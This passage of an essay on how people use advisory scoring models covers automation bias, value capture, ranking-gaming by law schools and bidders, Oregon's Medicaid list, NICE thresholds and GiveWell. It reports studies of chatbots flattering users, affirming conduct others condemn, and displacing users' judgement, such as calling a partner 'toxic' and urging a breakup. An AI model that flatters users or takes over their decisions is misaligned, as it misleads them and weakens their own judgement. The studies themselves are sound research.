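Suppose a councillor would notice 70% of a model's mistakes on her own but gives way in 60% of her disagreements with it. If she gives way as often when the model is wrong, she corrects only 28% of its mistakes. She might resist a plain error more often than the analysts resisted a defensible alternative, but the experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions give little reason to expect this.

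The early judgement is more useful if somebody records it. A council could have each member hand in a ranking of the flood plans before the scores appear. It could then look more closely at any plan on which a member and the model disagreed widely, even if the member now agrees with the model. A colleague who hasn't seen the scores could examine the disputed plan. Members would still be free to change their minds, but the council would have a record of the original disagreement.

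### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to click to request it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted many.

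People liked the most effective designs least, and those designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. An office that lets its staff choose their own software may therefore end up with the version that least protects their independent judgment. And since the questions about meals had right answers, the experiment can't show whether a pause brings people closer to their own values or only gives them time to rationalize agreeing with the model.

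Warnings take less effort, but they may not work. In earlier research that Rahman and colleagues describe, people wrote with the help of a language model biased towards one side of a debate. Most didn't notice its influence, and warning them did not reduce it.

### Arguments for both sides

The paper on the Anthropic experiment also suggests that an agent should present the case for each option. This addresses the most obvious weakness, that the analysts heard a good argument for one method and no equally good argument for the other. But a balanced presentation can still influence people, because somebody has to choose what to include and how much space to give it. In the study of value priorities, the chatbots recommended nothing, yet people's priorities shifted, and they shifted more than those of people who read a fixed text. It may therefore be safer to give people two written cases of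 equal length than to let them discuss the question with a chatbot.

Turner, who analyses data himself, suggests giving an AI assistant standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. The farming cooperative could do this easily, because four choices with two options each make only 16 analyses, and the agent could run them all. If 15 of them favoured expanding the programme, it would hardly matter who had picked the method. If they split eight to eight, the cooperative would know that it had to decide what it wanted the programme to achieve before the data could settle the question.

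A council can do the same with a value model by varying the weights, as it did for its flood plans. This protects people from being led to one answer without noticing the others, though it can't help with options or criteria missing from the model.

### Practice tenders with altered weights

An organisation can also use the method of the Anthropic experiment to measure how far its own staff follow a model. With the two bus offers, halving the weight on breakdowns puts A ahead of B. The city could give its officials a set of similar old tenders as an exercise and show each official, at random, either the original model or the altered one. If 80% choose B when the model favours B, and 30% choose B when the model favours A, the altered weight has lowered the share choosing B by 50 percentage points.

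Some movement would be reasonable, because an official who has never thought about what a breakdown is worth has to get a figure from somewhere, and half of €750,000 may seem as plausible to him as the full amount. To find out whether he would catch a real mistake, the city should include a few weights that are plainly wrong, like the 0.03 that the clerk typed by accident. It should tell the officials beforehand that some weights are wrong, but not which ones, and it would need many tenders or officials to get a reliable result.

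## How an advisory model becomes a target

A city's officials could catch every bad weight in those practice tenders and still follow the model without question five years later, even if the rules never change. They may come to care about the score itself or find that following the model keeps them out of trouble, and bus companies may learn to design their offers to score well. Officials who consult a chatbot have a further problem, because its makers may have trained it to win users' approval.

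### A step count that takes over

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple who wore Fitbits on holiday in Europe and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

His definition of value capture has three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still developing. Something around them presents an explicit version of a value, typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number. This version then comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life, though they have not adapted it to their own situation.

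The definition of value capture excludes people who still check a number against what they care about. Someone who wants to feel less clumsy after too many hours at a laptop can aim for a daily step count, then ask after a few months whether she feels any better. If she doesn't, she can drop the target or add others. Nguyen describes this as using a proxy "under full reflective control", because she still uses her fuller idea of health to decide whether to keep counting steps.

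Nguyen's exclusion depends on what people do, so advisory use does not meet it merely because the person may reject the model's output or revise the model. An official who is allowed to change the weights but hasn't looked at them for five years does not have reflective control. Checking the model also requires evidence other than its own score. A council that judges its flood model by the average score of the plans it has built will always judge the model favourably. It would learn more by asking residents what the last flood was like.

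A model can also fall outside the exclusion after an election, because the new councillors receive its values ready-made from outside. The councillors who argued for weeks about safety, cost and habitat know what they left out. Their successors get a spreadsheet with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and may not know that "safety" counts homes but not the people living in them.

Even people who write their own criteria can end up leaving out values that are hard to count. Nguyen calls this value swamping, and gives a slightly fictionalised example from his university, where the humanities departments joined forces to resist budget cuts. Everyone took part, and they agreed to push for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but these were left out because a changing set of representatives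 could not have tracked them over the years.

The hardest form to notice is "application capture", in which people still describe their values in the same words but use the metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth and then check her citations to see how her career is going. A questionnaire about her values would not reveal the problem. A better test for the council is to ask members for a plan that would score well on safety without making the town safer. A member who can't think of one has probably started to treat the score as the definition of safety.

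It is unclear how often a controlled proxy turns into capture. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe starting with a Fitbit for health or happiness and finding years later that they had forgotten the larger goal, but he gives no count of the users who kept that goal in mind. He also doesn't think capture is always bad. Standard values make it easier for people to act together, and he would accept the drawbacks for goals such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions. A town might likewise want flood criteria that stay fixed long enough for residents to plan around them.

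### What an official can defend

To avoid blame, an official may follow a model he thinks is wrong. Suppose he believes that the top-scoring bus has a 30% chance of being a bad buy and the runner-up has a 20% chance. The city would want him to choose the runner-up. But if a bad purchase brings him five times as much blame when he has overruled the model, his expected blame is 0.3 for following it and 5 × 0.2 = 1 for overruling it. Choosing the runner-up would be in his interest only if he thought the top-scoring bus was more than five times as likely to be a bad buy.

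His values and judgement are intact, so he would do very well in a practice tender, where nobody gets blamed. The score has become a target only because he could be blamed after a real one.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials tend to adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders distrust them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, federal law required the benefits of flood control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies disputed the Corps's figures, and the Corps responded with more uniform rules for calculating them. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, also made calculations but left more to their own judgement.

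Nguyen draws on Porter to explain why numbers are so useful for this. People in England once measured land in hides, each enough to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it less informative about what the land is worth to a family but much easier to administer from a distance. The official's reluctance about a bus, like the size of a hide, depends on firsthand knowledge. An auditor in another building can check that the weighted scores add up to 0.70, but can't easily check a hunch based on ten years of dealing with the manufacturer.

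Accountability doesn't always push people towards the model, though. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. A likely reason is that a low score gives a judge little protection. If she releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public may blame her whatever the score was, while few people will hear about a defendant she kept in jail unnecessarily. An organisation that wants to know whether its staff will start to follow a model automatically should therefore ask whom it blames and for which mistakes.

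### Law schools that changed to suit a ranking

The magazine *US News & World Report* ranks American law schools. Its ranking is a value model in advisory use, because applicants are free to ignore it. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the ranking's effects in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). According to Nguyen's summary, before the ranking existed, applicants often had to find out about each school's mission and think about what they wanted from a legal career. Some schools concentrated on research, others on corporate law or on serving their local communities. Once the ranking appeared, it came to dominate most applicants' choices.

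A school that spent money on a mission the formula didn't count would drop a few places and lose donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their distinctive missions and worked on entrance scores, grades and graduate employment instead. Espeland and Sauder also describe schools gaming the formula. Some moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, whose students weren't counted at the time, and some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs.

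Nguyen distinguishes the schools, which were responding to incentives, from the students, many of whom seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake. The schools' response may do more damage, because it also affects people who ignore the ranking. If a school gives up its mission of serving immigrant communities because other people rely on the score, an applicant who wanted that kind of school loses the option, even though her own judgement is unaffected.

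Officials who sometimes depart from the ranking don't prevent this either. Suppose a bus company can spend €100,000 on changes that raise its score without making its buses any better, and a contract is worth €2m in profit. If the official often overrules the model, coming top may raise the company's chance of winning by only 10 percentage points. That is still worth €200,000 in expected profit, so the company will spend the money. Once its rivals do the same, the scores will be a less reliable guide to quality than they were when the official first decided how far to trust them.

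### Advisers trained on approval

A user may treat a chatbot's advice as one opinion among several, but its developer may have trained it partly on how much users liked its answers. The conversation then involves both the user's value model, which she thinks she is discussing, and a model of what people approve of, which the developer used as a training target.

People seem to approve of being told they are right. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested 11 AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on requests for personal advice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that the main result was that AI affirms users 49% more than people do. The figures in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, suggest that this means percentage points.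 On general questions, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47 points higher. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models cleared the user in 51% of cases. The human rate was zero because the researchers had picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

The comparison shows that chatbots often approve of conduct that disinterested strangers condemn, which matters to anyone who consults one for an outside view. It doesn't show that chatbots flatter people more than their friends do, because the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and these may be harsher than a friend would be.

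More than 2,400 people took part in the experiments on how this affects users, according to HealthDay (2026). Those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The preprint covers 1,604 participants and reports these effects on seven-point scales. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. A flattering reply made them rate themselves 2.04 points more in the right than a critical one did, and 1.45 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds, and the differences were 1.04 and 0.49 points.

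The effects in the realistic experiment are smaller, especially on willingness to make amends. Everyone in both experiments used either a flattering or a critical chatbot, so part of the difference could come from critical chatbots making people more contrite than they would have been alone. But participants couldn't protect themselves by spotting the flattery, since HealthDay reports that they described both kinds of chatbot as objective equally often. In the preprint, they also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

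Flattery could easily undo the benefit of a value model. Suppose the councillor who gives safety a weight of 0.6 asks a chatbot whether that is reasonable, and it praises her concern for families near the river. Her colleague, who gives safety 0.3, asks the same question and is told that he is right to protect the town's budget. They had learned from the flood table exactly where they differed, but now each has a new reason to think the other is being stubborn.

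### When users like having their judgement displaced

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious cases in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude classified the conversations, and the researchers checked the classifiers against human labels. The cases were conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, lead her to value judgements that weren't really hers, or lead her to act against her values. As an example of such a value judgement, a user might ask repeatedly whether her partner was treating her badly, and Claude might call him "toxic" and tell her to leave without asking what she wanted from a relationship.

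Conversations with severe potential to displace someone's judgement were rare. Anthropic's summary gives rates of roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. A single transcript seldom shows whether the person's judgement was actually displaced. Users mostly asked for the verdicts and seldom argued with them, so this is closer to people handing over their decisions than to a machine persuading them to change their minds.

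To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to displace the user's judgement got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of displacement. The share was below average when the user seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted the model's value judgement. It was still above average for users who had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them.

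The drop in ratings after people acted is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, such as a user saying that a message Claude had drafted for her "wasn't me". People who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The high ratings beforehand don't have this problem, but only some users give ratings, and a thumbs up applies to the whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that sent the question back to them.

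If companies trained chatbots directly on these ratings, they might well get chatbots that displace people's judgement more often. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this process. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over the user's decision, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose the best. Choosing from more replies hardly changed how often the chosen reply took over the decision. This preference model therefore neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies, although the program that graded them was inconsistent enough to hide a modest effect.

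There is good evidence that people like flattering advice, but weaker evidence that current training passes this preference on to models. Anthropic says that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, and the models in the Stanford study are at least a year old. Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. Ratings collected a month later might show that a user regrets sending a message, but they would do little for a user who still believes what the chatbot told her.

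### Tooth caps and ectopic pregnancies

Public bodies have used value models for decades under pressure from auditors, companies and voters. In 1990 the state of Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. A commission drew up a list of about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments and ranked them by this formula:

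priority = cost / (expected benefit × years the benefit lasts)

A lower number meant a higher place. The state would then pay for everything above a line that depended on the budget.

David Hadorn gives some of the results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a tooth cost about $38 and brought a benefit of 0.08 for four years, on a scale where 1 is the difference between death and full health. Surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the patient, cost $4,015 and brought a benefit of 0.71 for 48 years. Both treatments cost a little under $120 for each year of full health gained, and tooth caps were one place higher on the list.

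The commission withdrew the list. It grouped the treatments into 17 categories, ranked the categories by their importance to individuals and society, and then moved many individual treatments by hand. The federal government rejected the revised plan in 1992 on the grounds that it could discriminate against disabled people. A further revision took effect in 1994. Tammy Tengs and colleagues later compared Oregon's ranking with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found little relationship.

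Opinions differ on what went wrong. Some of the data were poor, and better figures would have moved some of the strangest entries. But the formula may also have been working as intended. The state could cap about 106 teeth for the price of one operation, and on these figures the small benefits add up to roughly as much as the one large benefit. Hadorn argued that people feel a duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, and that a sum of small benefits doesn't reflect this duty. The commission could therefore have corrected the data or added a criterion for rescue.

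Oregon is still one of the better examples of people refusing to let a model become a target. The errors were easy to see because the list put familiar treatments next to each other and anyone could read it. The drawback of changing the list by hand is that it is much harder to argue with several commissioners' feeling that a treatment should move up than with a formula, where a critic can point to the part she objects to.

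### A threshold and a committee

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service should offer, assessing each one separately instead of ranking them all. Analysts estimate a treatment's cost for each additional quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health or the equivalent in longer but poorer health. A committee compares this cost with a threshold, hears from doctors, patients and the manufacturer, and publishes its reasons whether or not it recommends the treatment.

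For about two decades the usual threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. An agreement on medicines between the United Kingdom and the United States, announced in December 2025, raised it to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026.

Helen Dakin and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, found that cost per QALY alone correctly predicted 82% of past decisions. NICE recommends most treatments, so always guessing yes would also be fairly accurate, and the 82% figure doesn't show that the committees always agree with the model. They also found that a treatment had an even chance of rejection at about £40,000 per QALY, well above the official range at the time. The committees evidently departed from the threshold, mostly in favour of the treatment.

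Fixed weights have since replaced some of that discretion. From 2009 the committees could accept a higher cost for treatments that extended the lives of people close to death. In 2022 NICE replaced this rule with weights for severe conditions, which multiply the QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. With the higher weight, a ceiling of £35,000 per QALY becomes £59,500 per unweighted QALY. This treats patients with different diseases more consistently and gives companies less to dispute. Based on Porter's account, one would expect such a change from a body that has to defend its decisions against appeals from companies.

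Companies adapt to the threshold too. If a new drug gives patients half a QALY more than the old one and all other costs are equal, a company that expects NICE to accept £35,000 per QALY can charge up to £17,500 more than the old drug costs. It has little reason to charge less. But a company whose drug is too expensive to meet the threshold has a reason to offer a discount, and NICE recommends many drugs only after the company offers one. This adaptation can therefore save the health service money as well as cost it money.

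Even an important number may rarely get revised. The threshold stayed the same through 20 years of inflation and then rose as part of a trade negotiation. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the health service was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000 elsewhere in its budget, which suggests that paying £30,000 for one displaces more health than it buys. Other economists dispute that estimate, but it is at least an attempt to measure what the threshold is supposed to represent.

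### A charity evaluator that distrusts its own estimates

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, estimates how much good a programme does per dollar and compares this with giving the money directly to poor households. It calls cost-effectiveness the most important input to its assessment of a programme's impact, but it also considers how strong the evidence is and whether the programme has effects that the estimate leaves out.

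Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, explained part of the reasoning in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011). A donor should discount a very high estimate based on little evidence, just as a city should be wary of a surprisingly good offer from an unfamiliar bus maker.

GiveWell's estimates also depend on value judgments, such as how many families' incomes it would have to double for a year to do as much good as saving a child's life. For some years, its staff each entered their own answers and GiveWell used the median. It later gave most of the weight to surveys of donors and of people in Ghana and Kenya similar to those the programmes serve. It publishes the spreadsheets, so donors who disagree with a value can change it and see how the estimates change.

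It is hard to tell whether GiveWell's departures from its estimates improve its grants, because someone would have to follow up the programmes it turned down as well as those it funded. GiveWell has more freedom than NICE to depart from its estimates because no company can appeal against its decisions and its donors can leave. A health ministry that copied its methods couldn't expect the same freedom.

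### Asking for reasons either way

In *Is There a Role for Benefit-Cost Analysis in Environmental, Health, and Safety Regulation?* (1996), the economist Kenneth Arrow and ten colleagues argued that American agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of every major regulation, but that the result should not bind the head of the agency. If the expected costs far exceeded the expected benefits, they thought the agency should have to justify going ahead.

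Letting officials depart from the model's analysis if they explain why is sensible, and it keeps the decision with a person. But officials who follow the model don't have to explain anything, which gives busy ones a reason to agree with it. An organisation could remove this difference by asking for written reasons in both cases. If that takes too much time, it could review a random tenth of all decisions, so that those that agree with the score may also be checked.

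The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements. They thought more carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain it to an audience that cared how they decided and whose own view they didn't know. When they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to say it. Asking people for reasons after they decide, on behalf of a manager known to like the model, could therefore make matters worse.

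People can also borrow their reasons from the model. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's farming experiment justified their choices with the agent's arguments. If the official has to explain on a form why he chose offer B, he will summarize the score table. Asking what would have made him choose offer A would be more useful, because the table doesn't contain the answer.

### Revising, comparing and withholding scores

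Scheduled revision follows directly from Nguyen's idea of reflective control, but there is little evidence on how well it works. *US News* has changed its formula several times, and law schools adjusted to each new version. But the publisher made those revisions, whereas value capture is a failure of the people who use a score. A council could ask new members to set their own weights before they see the old ones. If they choose 0.3 for safety and the spreadsheet has 0.5, the council can discuss the difference.

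The same research on rankings gives some support for using several models side by side. Sauder and Espeland (2006), in *Strength in Numbers?*, compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank in different ways. A business school that did badly in one ranking could point to another, and no single formula had as much power over business schools as over law schools. The comparison rests on interviews, and the two kinds of school differ in other ways. Having several models also gives an official more chances to find one that supports what he already wanted. If they all leave out the village downstream, their agreement will make a bad plan look safer.

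Warnings alone don't seem to be enough to stop a model from becoming a target. Nguyen repeats the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The index came with a long report explaining how much it oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and became very interested in their rank, even though no money depended on it. Publishing the separate scores without a total ought to make a model harder to use as a target, but anyone with the scores can add them up, and a newspaper probably will. Leaving out the total also brings back the problem of the councillor who always takes the safest plan. There seems to be no direct test of whether leaving it out improves decisions.

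The law sometimes rules these safeguards out. European Union rules normally require a city to publish its criteria and their weights when it invites offers for a large contract, and the city can't change them once the offers are in. This prevents officials from adjusting the weights to favour a particular bidder, but it also means the city has to make any revisions before it invites offers. Its officials could apply the proposed weights to the offers from the last three tenders and ask whether they would have been happy with the winning buses.
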